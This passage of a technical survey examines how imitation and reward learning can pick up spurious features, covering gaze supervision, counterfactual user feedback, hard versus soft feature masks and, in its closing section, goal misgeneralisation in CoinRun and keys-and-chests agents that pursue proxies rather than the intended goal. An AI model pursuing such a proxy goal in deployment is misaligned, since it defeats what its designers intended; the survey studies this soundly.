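N = 2πe · r · exp(−2h/d)

which approaches a constant as d grows. The measure can even favour a longer list. With r = 1 and 100 samples, the entropy is −8.8 for ten features and −17.7 for twenty, as if the policy with twenty features were the more certain.

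The total squared error of the weights is a better guide. It is the sum of d variances, or dr/N, which in the same example is 0.1 for ten features and 0.2 for twenty. Doubling the data makes up for doubling the features. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives a more exact formula for normally distributed features. The expected excess error in prediction is

σ²d/(n − d − 1)

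where σ² is the variance of the noise and n the number of samples. With σ² = 1, keeping this error to 0.1 takes 111 samples for 10 features and 1,101 for 100. The growth is linear.

Linear growth is still a strong reason to shorten the list when the input is a camera image. Each image from CIVIL's main camera has 200 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 120,000 numbers. For the cup robot, however, the null space is a bigger problem than linear growth. Mourtada proves that if the samples may all share an exact linear relation, like the one between the cup and the bowl, the worst-case error is infinite however many samples there are.

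### Where the teacher looks

Teachers cannot easily put every cue they use into words, but an eye tracker can record where they look without interrupting the demonstration. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) groups gaze-based methods into families. Some penalise the policy for attending to places where the person did not look. Others crop or filter the image around the predicted gaze point. A third family trains one network to predict both the gaze and the action.

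Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, present a method of the penalising kind. It first turns the gaze recordings into a mask for each image. For image i, with the gaze at the point (xᵢ, yᵢ), the mask is

ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I)

where j runs from −k to k and N is a bell-shaped bump centred on the gaze point j images away. The mask thus includes earlier glances, because people remember what they have just seen, and later ones, because the eyes often land on an object shortly before it becomes important. Since α and β are less than 1, more distant glances count for less and spread more widely. With α = 0.7, the value for the Atari games, a glance three images away has about a third of the weight of the current one. A steady gaze adds up over several images, while the quick jumps between objects nearly vanish. The last step rescales the mask to values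 from 0 to 1, which gives gᵢ.

The training loss adds a gaze term to that of behavioural cloning:

L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) · Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is one of N images, M is the number of pixels in a mask, and ψ is the layers of the policy that process the image. The function φ condenses their output into a map of how strongly the network responds to each part of the image. The gaze term is small when the network responds most strongly where the person looked. This is a soft mask, because the policy still receives the whole image and λ sets how heavily training penalizes responses elsewhere. Once trained, the policy can run without an eye tracker.

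Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the method with a short proof. They divide whatever produces an image into causal factors s, on which the right action depends, and confounders t, which merely accompany it. They assume that changing the confounders would not change where the expert looks:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

where "do" means that someone sets the factors deliberately. Suppose also that φ is invertible, so that the gaze map determines everything the network has extracted from the image. The action is then a function of the gaze map alone. Since the confounders do not affect the gaze map, they cannot affect the action.

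Both conditions are doubtful, as the researchers acknowledge. Even an expert can glance at a distraction. And a policy that received only the gaze map would be robust but often useless, because the map would show that the driver was looking at a traffic light but not whether the light was red. The actual φ averages over many channels of the network and is not invertible, so the policy can retain the colour of the light, but it can also retain a confounder, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof explains why gaze might help, but evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

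The mask is also purely spatial. If the bowl touches the cup, a bump centred on the cup covers part of the bowl too, so the gaze term does not discourage the policy from using that part.

### What gaze adds in games and driving

For the experiments, people played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and drove for 71 minutes in CARLA, a driving simulator, while an eye tracker under the monitor recorded their gaze. The researchers discarded any episode in which the person was distracted or performed poorly. They chose ten driving tasks in which they expected causal confusion and collected 20 demonstrations of each.

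They trained the Atari policies on two versions of each game. The second version adds a symbol showing the previous action to the image, which policies can use as a shortcut because players often repeat an action. The table gives the average change in score relative to plain cloning on the same version.

| Method | How it uses gaze | Ordinary games | With the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Adds the gaze map to the image as an extra channel | −11.8% | −1.4% |
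| AGIL | Processes a gaze-filtered copy of the image in parallel | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Contrastive | Compares copies with relevant or irrelevant areas blurred | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| CGL | Penalises ignoring places where the player looked | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GRIL | Predicts the gaze point together with the action | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | Uses gaze to decide which parts of the network to switch off at random | 9.6% | 17.9% |
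| OREO | Uses no gaze; hides whole objects at random | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | Penalises responses that do not match the gaze mask | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | Combines the two | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Gaze helped most when a symbol had been planted in the game as a shortcut. In the ordinary games, OREO matched GABRIL without any eye tracking. With the symbol present, GABRIL gained more than twice as much as OREO, but often recovered only part of the lost score. In DemonAttack, the symbol cut the cloning policy's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL brought it back to 437. In Asterix, GABRIL recovered the whole loss.

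According to the paper's abstract, GABRIL's improvement over behavior cloning was 179% larger than that of other methods in Atari and 76% larger in CARLA. These percentages compare the sizes of the improvements, so they don't show how much GABRIL raised the score.

The 76% comes from driving routes that were in the training data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report CARLA driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other faults, of 49.68 for cloning, 54.35 for the contrastive method and 57.90 for GABRIL. GABRIL's gain over cloning was 8.22 points, 76% more than the runner-up's 4.67. On unfamiliar routes, GABRIL scored 25.55, barely ahead of AGIL at 25.44 and GRIL at 25.27, while cloning scored 17.03. Using gaze helped on those routes, but it made almost no difference which of these three methods used it. The researchers trained only one model per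 method, so small differences mean little.

The paper does not show how the 179% figure was calculated, and GABRIL's results alone do not produce it. GABRIL's gains in the two versions of the games add up to 40.1 percentage points. The best gains by methods without GABRIL were OREO's 13.0 and GMD's 17.9, which add up to 30.9, so GABRIL's total is 30% higher. The 179% figure probably comes from GABRIL combined with GMD, whose gains total 55.4. That is 179% *of* 30.9, or 79% more.

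None of this tests the assumption that gaze ignores confounders. The symbols seem to have been added to the Atari images after the gaze recordings, in which case the players could not have looked at them. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) certainly did this in a later driving experiment, drawing arrows and a fake brake light along the top of images that already had gaze recordings. A real dashboard light is in front of the driver and may well attract a glance. GABRIL is also not designed for temporal rather than spatial shortcuts, such as inferring the next action from the car's recent motion.

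### Can software supply the gaze?

Gong and colleagues point out other practical limits of gaze: eye tracking needs special hardware, the recordings are noisy, and people notice things in peripheral vision without looking at them. AutoFocus-IL replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model, which receives 25 images from each demonstration and describes the task and the objects that might appear. A detector finds and tracks those objects. The vision-language model then selects the ones that matter for the expert's current action, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. A mask highlights the selected objects, and training penalizes the policy for responding to other parts of the image.

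On GABRIL's driving recordings, AutoFocus-IL raised the driving score from 47.83 to 62.36 on familiar routes and from 12.20 to 30.17 on new ones. The best method using human gaze scored about two points lower in each case. That margin is smaller than the standard errors of AutoFocus-IL's scores (3.89 and 2.83), so the experiment shows only that the software did about as well as human gaze. On a real robot arm with distractors in the background, AutoFocus-IL lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts and cloning in 1 of 10.

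The largest test on current robot policies favours real gaze. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on an eye-tracking screen. Because the operator watches one camera at a time and the policy uses several, software calculates where each gaze point lies in the other views, or uses the centre of the image when it cannot. The researchers then trained π₀.₅, a large pretrained policy, with a penalty for mismatch between its attention and the operator's gaze.

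Average success over 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with 100 attempts per task and method, and no task got worse. In six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also varied the source of the attention targets:

| Attention target | Average success, six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Spread evenly over the image | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Predicted by off-the-shelf software | 67.2% |
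| Real human gaze | 73.5% |

The advantage therefore depended on where the policy's attention was concentrated. But gaze predicted by software produced more than half of the gain from real gaze. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also reports that the output of a predictor trained on a modest amount of human gaze consistently improved policies in a simulated benchmark.

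The strength of the penalty mattered as much as its source. With λ at 0.001, the success rate across the six tasks was 73.5%. It fell to 58.0% at 0.01, slightly worse than without gaze, and to 38.0% at 10. Making the model's attention follow the eyes too closely evidently interferes with learning the actions. GABRIL's best settings varied even more widely, from 10 in Atari to 0.0001 in CARLA, although the two methods' scales are not comparable. Anyone who uses gaze for a new task must therefore tune λ, which requires test situations.

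Half of the attempts in the 18 tasks took place in altered scenes, with objects moved, their appearance changed or new distractors added. Gaze raised success about as much in these scenes (from 40.3% to 50.3%) as in familiar ones (from 55.8% to 66.8%), so the gap between them barely changed (15.5 percentage points without gaze, 16.5 with it). If gaze mainly kept the policy from relying on features that had accompanied the target in training, it should have helped more in the altered scenes. Instead, it made the policy better at finding and handling objects in both kinds of scene. However, the altered scenes did not isolate any one such feature, so a test like the one with the moved bowl might turn out differently.

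### Asking the user after a failure

Teachers who use markers or gaze indicate what matters without knowing what the policy has learned. Asking them after a failure lets them start from the policy's mistake. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks a factory-trained robot for a mug and watches it crash. The mug is glass, and the robot trained only with ceramic and metal ones. The user cannot tell whether the material, the table or the mug's position caused the crash.

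Their method, DFA, works in this order:

1. The user demonstrates the task once in the scene where the robot failed.
2. The software edits the starting scene, for example by changing an object's colour or removing an object, and runs the policy on each edited version. It looks for the edit that changes the fewest concepts and makes every action of the policy fall within a set distance ε of the user's action.
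3. The user watches the failure next to the successful run in the edited scene, and decides whether the edited concept should matter for the task.
4. If it should not, the software copies the user's demonstration with every possible value of that concept, leaves the actions unchanged, and trains the policy further on the copies.

The edited run is a counterfactual that shows what the robot would have done if the mug had been ceramic. The search finds which features the policy reacts to, and the user decides whether it should react to those features. The user's answer is then used to generate the varied demonstrations that the original training lacked, rather than to create a mask. VIMA has 81 colours and textures, so a single demonstration and the answer that colour is irrelevant yield 81 examples in which the colour changes and the action stays the same.

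A small pilot study showed why users need the counterfactual. Peng and colleagues asked five people to pick out, without the counterfactual, the relevant concepts in VIMA tasks, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many because they could not tell how a concept would affect the robot and included it to be safe. The other three listed too few. When the instruction was to put an object on the blue pan, they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, because it did not occur to them that the goal could be anything other than a pan.

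The main study had 20 participants and 12 tasks in three simulated settings: a simple navigation game, a maze with a key and a door, and VIMA. Participants tried to identify what had changed between training and the failed test. Accuracy was significantly higher with counterfactuals in all three settings (p < 0.001), with the largest gain in VIMA, which had the most concepts to choose from. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the same people answered first without the counterfactual and then with it. If they did, part of the improvement may come from a second look.

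Users must also judge whether the changed concept matters to the task. The researchers assigned each participant a goal, such as going to any object or specifically to the blue one, which determined whether it did. When the concept mattered, participants recognised this 79% of the time. The other 21% of the time, they approved a change that they should have rejected. If the goal is the blue object, for example, DFA then trains the robot on copies in which that object has become red, green or yellow but the action is still to go to it, so the robot learns to ignore a feature that the task needs.

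Peng and colleagues then trained policies further and found that more accurate feedback led to better performance with the same number of demonstrations. They simulated this feedback using the participants' accuracy rates, not their individual answers. The software varied the correct concept as often as participants had identified it, and a random concept otherwise. A program, rather than the participants, also gave perfect demonstrations, so the study does not show how well the search handles a clumsy demonstration, since there may be no edited scene that matches it.

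The search also needs an image editor and a list of everything that might have changed. It tries the possible values one by one, which is feasible for two properties of four objects but not for a cluttered kitchen. The user can declare one colour or all colours irrelevant, but cannot accept blue and green while excluding red.

The list also limits the diagnosis. In these experiments it contained colours, shapes and the presence of extra objects, but not positions. When an object had only moved, the right answer for participants was that nothing on the list explained the failure. The same would be true of the robot that reaches for the bowl. Recolouring the bowl would not send the gripper to the cup, and removing it would leave the policy without the object it had learned to follow. Only moving the bowl back beside the cup would reveal the mistake, and somebody would need to have put the bowl's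 position on the list.

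## Should features judged irrelevant be deleted or only discouraged?

People and language models sometimes mark a feature as irrelevant when the task needs it. If the feature is then deleted from the input, the policy cannot learn to use it, however many demonstrations it gets. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) therefore keeps every feature in the input and penalises the model for reacting to the ones marked irrelevant. This soft mask lets the model still use a feature that was marked by mistake, but the model can also keep relying on a shortcut that the mask correctly identified.

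### The masking loss

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Masked IRL uses the same maximum-entropy method as ALGAE, but its reward model r(s | ℓ) is a neural network that takes both the state s and the instruction ℓ as input, so one model can serve many preferences.

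In the experiments, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 dimensions: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the state, and sets mⱼ to 1 if dimension j matters and to 0 otherwise. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and the other 13 dimensions as irrelevant.

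During training, the software adds a random number between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant dimension at a time. If s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with dimension j changed in this way, the masking loss is the average over the demonstrations of

L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

The factor 1 − mⱼ is zero for relevant dimensions, so the reward can respond to them freely. Training minimises

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

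where L_IRL is small when the demonstrated paths are probable under the reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once trained, the reward model needs only the state and the instruction. A hard mask, which multiplies the irrelevant dimensions by zero, requires a new mask for every new instruction.

### What happens to a feature that the mask wrongly excludes

Suppose the reward is linear and a dimension has weight w. Adding noise ε to it changes the reward by wε. Since ε averages one half, the penalty on that dimension is |w|/2. Let (w − 1)² stand in for the IRL loss, so that the demonstrations fit best when w = 1. If the mask wrongly marks the dimension as irrelevant, training minimises

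(w − 1)² + λw/2

which gives w = 1 − λ/4, or 0.9 at λ = 0.4. A hard mask gives 0.

This protection depends on how much the demonstrations reveal about the feature. Let g be the squared error that removing the feature would add after refitting the other weights. The first term then becomes g(w − 1)², and the result is

w = 1 − λ/(4g)

or 0 if λ is at least 4g. In the example above, g = 1. The table shows other cases with λ = 0.4.

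| Feature marked irrelevant | g | Right weight | Soft mask | Hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, varies independently | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Needed, correlation of 0.95 with a feature marked relevant | 0.0975 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed, constant in the demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, exact duplicate of the relevant feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, more precise than the relevant feature | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

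If a bowl always stands beside the cup, the two features are exact duplicates. Moving all the weight from the bowl to the cup then lowers the penalty without worsening the fit, so even a tiny λ is enough to remove the bowl's influence. But if the mask wrongly marks the cup as irrelevant and the bowl as relevant, the penalty moves all the weight to the bowl, just as a hard mask would. A correlation of 0.95 is almost as bad, because the demonstrations then contain some evidence that the cup matters, but too little to outweigh the penalty.

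A penalty does not protect a needed feature that never varies in the demonstrations. This may be common, because people can underemphasise features that are physically difficult to demonstrate or hard to keep in mind (Merker, Walker and Bobu, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 2026). The robot in that paper asks for more demonstrations of such features, and a penalty cannot replace those demonstrations.

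In the last row, the soft version fails even though the mask is correct. Suppose the cup is partly hidden from the camera, so the robot measures its position with some error, while the bowl is fully visible. Using the bowl then improves the fit, and half of the weight stays on it. Raising λ to 0.8 would remove that weight, but it would also remove any wrongly excluded feature that was needed and had the same g. This is because the penalty depends only on how useful a feature is in the demonstrations, where a good shortcut is also useful.

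Neural networks can also use a shortcut without incurring a penalty from the loss, because the noise changes only one dimension at a time. For example, a reward that used the median of three copies of the shortcut would stay the same when one copy changed.

### Hard and soft masks in simulation

Hwang and colleagues built simulated preferences from five features: the mug's orientation and its distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each preference favours, avoids or ignores each feature, which gives 242 combinations, excluding the one that ignores all five. They trained reward models on 40 preferences, fine-tuned them on 30 new ones, and measured how often a model's choice between two unseen paths agreed with the true reward (the win rate).

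The researchers compared soft and hard masking with LC-RL, an earlier method in which the reward model receives the instruction but no mask. They tested both kinds of masking with correct masks and with masks from GPT-4o. With correct masks, both beat LC-RL. With GPT-4o's masks, soft masking still matched or beat LC-RL, but hard masking did poorly, especially when there were many demonstrations. This fits the researchers' explanation that a hard mask deletes information the model needs, which more demonstrations cannot restore.

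Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. To perform comparably, hard masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations and LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many, though the paper gives 4.7 as a maximum in its abstract and as an average elsewhere. By this measure, using any mask mattered far more than whether it was hard or soft. The study did not deliberately add a misleading companion object like the bowl, so masking probably reduced the number of demonstrations needed by ignoring chance correlations in small samples.

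### Ambiguous instructions

People often say "Stay away" without naming an object, or "Table" without saying whether to approach or avoid it. Masked IRL tries to complete such instructions before making a mask. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between its endpoints, and proposes a fuller instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If the demonstrator took a wide detour around the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". When several readings fit, GPT-5 is supposed to return all of them. In tests with six simple preferences, its proposals included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

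Hwang and colleagues then measured the precision and recall of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of dimensions marked relevant that are relevant, so inclusion errors lower it. Recall is the share of relevant dimensions that the mask marks as relevant, so omission errors lower it.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

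Clarifying the instructions removed many inclusion errors but no omission errors. The paper states that clarification improved every measure, but recall fell slightly, by about one standard error. When an instruction is vague, the language model may mark everything the person could have meant. A clarified instruction names a particular object, and if that object is the wrong one, the mask leaves out the right one.

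On new preferences, every method had a higher win rate with clarified instructions. Masked IRL with clarified instructions did 21.4% better than LC-RL with ambiguous ones, but this difference reflects both masking and clarification. The researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

The masks for clear instructions had perfect recall, meaning they left out nothing relevant, which makes the poor results of hard masking harder to explain. However, the recall figures cover only preferences about distance to the table, the laptop or the person. The main experiment also included the mug's orientation, which depends on particular entries in a rotation matrix, and a language model could easily pick the wrong ones.

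### Results on a real robot arm

In the real-robot test, two experts guided a robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues then measured regret on new preferences, which is the true reward lost when the robot follows the path its learned reward function ranks highest instead of the best available path. Masked IRL's regret was 59.4% lower than LC-RL's with correct masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks, so errors in GPT-4o's masks removed about a quarter of the improvement.

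Masked IRL's rewards also changed less than the other methods' when the researchers added noise to irrelevant dimensions. The masking loss trains for this stability, so the lower regret is better evidence that the method helps. The researchers set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the robot, which suggests λ needs tuning for each setting.

### When a soft penalty acts like a deletion

In a linear model, the masking loss is a version of the lasso, a statistical method that penalises the absolute size of each weight. Statisticians have tested similar penalties on much longer lists of features.

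In *Learning Credible Models*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017) developed a penalty that favours features experts have marked as relevant. They proved that an unmarked feature gets a weight of zero if it is an exact duplicate of a marked one. They used the penalty to predict which hospital patients would catch a *Clostridium difficile* infection, using records with 4,739 variables, of which experts recognised 264 as risk factors. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a patient who became infected above one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

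| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the experts' 264 variables | 0.598 |
| Penalty favouring the experts' variables | 0.753 |
| Same penalty, experts' marks shuffled at random | 0.748 |
| Ordinary lasso, no expert input | 0.760 |

Deleting every feature the experts had not marked made the predictions much worse, while a soft penalty on unmarked features did almost no harm, even when the marks were random. The experts' marks did not improve the predictions, although they made the model rely more on recognised risk factors. The test patients came from the same hospital in the following year, so most shortcuts in the records probably still worked.

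With less data, a soft penalty can do much more damage. In LLM-Lasso, a language model rates each feature's importance from 1 to 5, and a feature rated w gets a penalty proportional to w^(−η). The exponent η sets how much the ratings count, and the software chooses it by testing values from 0 to 10 on held-out data. The penalty on a feature rated 1 is five times that on a feature rated 5 when η = 1, but almost ten million times as large when η = 10, which in effect deletes the feature rated 1.

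In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) simulated data with 1,000 features, 20 of them relevant. With 100 samples and mediocre ratings, LLM-Lasso never selected a relevant feature with the lowest rating. With poor or mediocre ratings, its error in estimating the weights was up to 1.64 times that of the ordinary lasso. The held-out tests should have led to a lower η, but Skinner and colleagues suggest that mediocre ratings can make those tests unreliable.

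Their alternative is a Bayesian model that starts with a 50% probability that the ratings are worthless and updates this as it fits the data. With this model, random ratings left the error almost unchanged, while good ones cut it to about a quarter. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) applies a similar idea to robots. It treats what a person says as probabilistic evidence about which reward features matter, and combines this evidence with the person's physical corrections.

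### Shortcuts that survive a correct mask

With some soft methods, shortcuts become harder to suppress as their number grows. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analyse a method that adds random noise to the features a person has marked irrelevant and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the right answer exactly in training, while the only relevant feature equals it plus an error with variance 1/K. The relevant feature then gets the weight

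K/(K + D)

With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 if there is one shortcut but only 0.1 if there are 90. The model spreads its reliance over so many shortcuts that the noise in them mostly averages out. Images are prone to this problem because a single irrelevant object covers many pixels. In a linear model, Masked IRL's penalty avoids the problem because it sums absolute weights, and splitting a weight among several features does not reduce that sum.

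Heo and colleagues tested several soft methods on images of handwritten digits, each next to a decoy that revealed the digit in training but not in the test. The methods used a human-style mask that marked the decoy as irrelevant. An ordinary classifier was right 15.1% of the time, and training with random noise in the decoy raised this only to 29.5%. Training with noise chosen to do the most damage raised it to 67.6%, and adding a penalty on the model's sensitivity to the decoy raised it to 96.9%. Soft methods can therefore suppress a strong shortcut, but a simple one may leave most of the errors.

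### Giving the policy both images

One variant of LGA gives the policy the original image alongside the masked one, and neither deletes nor penalises anything. Peng and colleagues call this "more conservative" than using the mask alone. If the mask leaves out an obstacle, the obstacle still appears in the original image.

The policy can also still use the bowl's position. In the linear example, the inputs are now the positions of the cup, the bowl and the white patch that marks the cup, and in training all three are equal. Gradient descent starting from zero gives each a weight of one third. When the cup is later at 2 and the bowl at 5, the gripper goes to 3, which is closer to the cup than the unmasked policy's 3.5 but still misses. This variant did well in LGA's tests, but none of them separated the cup from the bowl in this way.

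Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, compared several ways of using masks in seven simulated robot tasks. They trained every policy on 100 demonstrations per task in uncluttered scenes. The hard mask keeps only the 3D points that belong to the robot arm and the selected objects. The "extra input" method, which is the closest to LGA's variant, supplies both the mask and the full image. Qi and Yang's own method adds a learned marker to the network's visual features wherever the mask selects an object, without discarding anything. The first four columns of the table show success rates without added clutter.

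| Method | Cube | Can, clear path | Can, obstacle | Average, seven tasks | Average with clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 85% | 84% | 7% | 28.6% | 16.4% |
| No mask | 41% | 82% | 75% | 50.7% | 41.0% |
| Mask as extra input | 69% | 82% | 77% | 55.9% | 36.8% |
| Learned marker | 54% | 86% | 83% | 60.7% | 59.7% |

The hard mask did best when the robot only had to place a cube, because the selected objects were all that mattered. It failed when an obstacle was in the can's path, because the mask did not include the obstacle. Supplying the mask as an extra input avoided this failure in uncluttered scenes. In clutter, however, that method's success rate with the obstacle fell from 77% to 3%, and its average fell below that of the policy with no mask. This may be because the masks were perfect in training but came from image-recognition software in the tests. The learned marker was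 much less affected, even though it used the same imperfect masks.

Since a marker does not discourage the policy from using anything, Qi and Yang had to deal with misleading colours separately. During training, they painted the selected objects in random colours and left the rest of the image unchanged. In one kitchen task, the robot should take the pot off the stove if the stove light is green and put butter in the pot if it is red. Their policy succeeded in 88% of the green trials and 71% of the red ones. An unmasked policy trained with random colours across the whole image succeeded in only 25% and 19%, because the colour changes also affected the light.

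Hard masks sometimes fail because they aren't updated. In *HSC-VLA* (2026), a robot had to collect several bowls and put them together. It succeeded 10% of the time with a mask fixed at the start, and 72% when the software updated the mask after each interaction.

### Choosing by the likely error

A soft mask is better when the main risk is an omission error and the demonstrations vary the feature independently. This will often be the case when a language model produces the mask and nobody checks it. If a person knows that a feature is a shortcut, deleting it is safer, because a soft penalty may leave some weight on any shortcut that improves the fit. A designer can also combine the two, deleting known shortcuts and only penalising features that a language model rates as unlikely to matter. When the task involves obstacles or other surroundings that nobody can list in advance, it makes more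 sense to highlight the important objects in the full image than to hide the rest.

None of these designs corrects an inclusion error, because hard and soft masks both leave every feature marked relevant untouched.

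## Does choosing the features stop an agent from pursuing the wrong goal?

The agent that kept gathering shields had no irrelevant feature for a mask to remove. The same problem can arise whenever the features an agent needs to act also define an unintended goal. The best-known examples come from video games, where agents learn from reward instead of copying demonstrations.

### The coin and the keys

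Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so the agents could not rely on memorised routes. They learned to reach the coin reliably, but when the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

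The coin still had some influence on the agents. A player who cannot see the coin will bump into it sometimes, but the agents missed it less often than the researchers calculated such a player would.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. A linear sketch shows why a few levels can matter so much. Let d be 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let the right action be equal to d. The policy is

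a = wd + k

where k is a constant. If the coin is always to the right, training only requires that w + k = 1. The policy with w = 0 and k = 1, which always goes right, is then perfect. A single level with the coin on the left adds the condition −w + k = −1, and only w = 1 and k = 0 satisfies both. With 2% of such levels, always going right has an average squared error of 0.08. That is small, but it gives training something to correct.

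Training needed more variety in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, perhaps because a mouse that heads for the corner of a small region always ends up close to the cheese.

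In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

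Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 6 chests. An agent that collects every key can open 3 chests, so "collect keys" and "open chests" lead to the same total. With 6 keys and 3 chests, an agent needs only 3 keys to open every chest, but one pursuing "collect keys" would still collect all 6.

### When can a mask remove the wrong goal?

Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels but did not try masks, so any claim about what a mask would do in their games rests on argument alone.

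A mask can remove a proxy that depends on features the task doesn't need. In one of the maze experiments, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. If a person had specified that shape matters and colour does not, the software could have painted every object the same colour, and the agent could have told them apart only by shape.

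The wall in CoinRun is different because the agent has to jump when it reaches one, so a safe abstraction cannot merge being in front of a wall with being on open ground. The mask must therefore keep the walls, and the agent can still learn the policy "go to the wall at the end". In training, this policy gets as much reward as "go to the coin".

A more careful mask that hid only the end wall would probably not be enough, and a person would have to suspect the wall in advance to design it. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. If the agent had a goal, its behaviour suggests that the goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

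An agent can learn to always go right without relying on a spurious feature. In the linear sketch, the mask removes everything except the direction of the coin, but the constant k still lets the policy ignore that direction. A designer could leave k out of the formula, but a deep network has no single term to remove, because it can produce a constant bias toward going right from any input it still receives, such as the image of the agent.

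In keys-and-chests, a person would have to mark both keys and chests as relevant. Hiding the inventory display would stop the agent from chasing the pictures of keys in it, but these agents had no memory, so the display was their only record of how many keys they held. Shah and colleagues report a similar problem with an agent that had learned to follow an expert bot and competently followed an "anti-expert" too. The expert's position had been useful in training, so a person might well have marked it as relevant.

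A mask could still help indirectly, by making the intended goal easier to learn than the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that use simpler features, or provide more frequent feedback, than the intended goal. Highlighting the coin might therefore make an agent more likely to pursue it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that conspicuous features influence which goals agents pursue. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents tended to prefer objects that shared certain features with their training goal. Shape usually affected their choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. But Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape, so a designer cannot easily predict which feature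 an agent will follow.

### Restricting the reward instead of the policy

Giving the reward model a separate, shorter mask seems to solve the problem of features that serve both action and goal, because the reward model doesn't need the features used to choose actions, such as when to jump. In CoinRun, the reward model could use a single feature, whether the agent is touching the coin. In keys-and-chests, it could use the number of chests opened. The policy would still receive the walls and the keys, but they could not contribute to the reward.

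The reward in CoinRun already depended only on the coin. The agents learned to go right anyway, because going right earned the full reward in the training levels. A reward model restricted to exactly the right features would only reproduce the reward these agents already had. If a policy learns by trial and error in levels where the proxy and the goal coincide, no choice of reward features can separate them.

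The training method can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents consisted of an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's learning. The critic needs more features than the reward model's short mask includes, because walls and enemies affect the chance of reaching the coin. In CoinRun, the critic gave much higher estimates near the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In the levels with a permeable wall, its estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies from the same correct reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could go wrong even if the critic were right.

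Restricting the reward model is more useful when the agent plans with it in the new situation, as the robot arm did in the tests of Masked IRL. If the coin has moved, a planner that values only the coin will choose a route to its new position, regardless of where it was in earlier levels. The planner also needs a model of what its actions will do, and that model can include all the walls.

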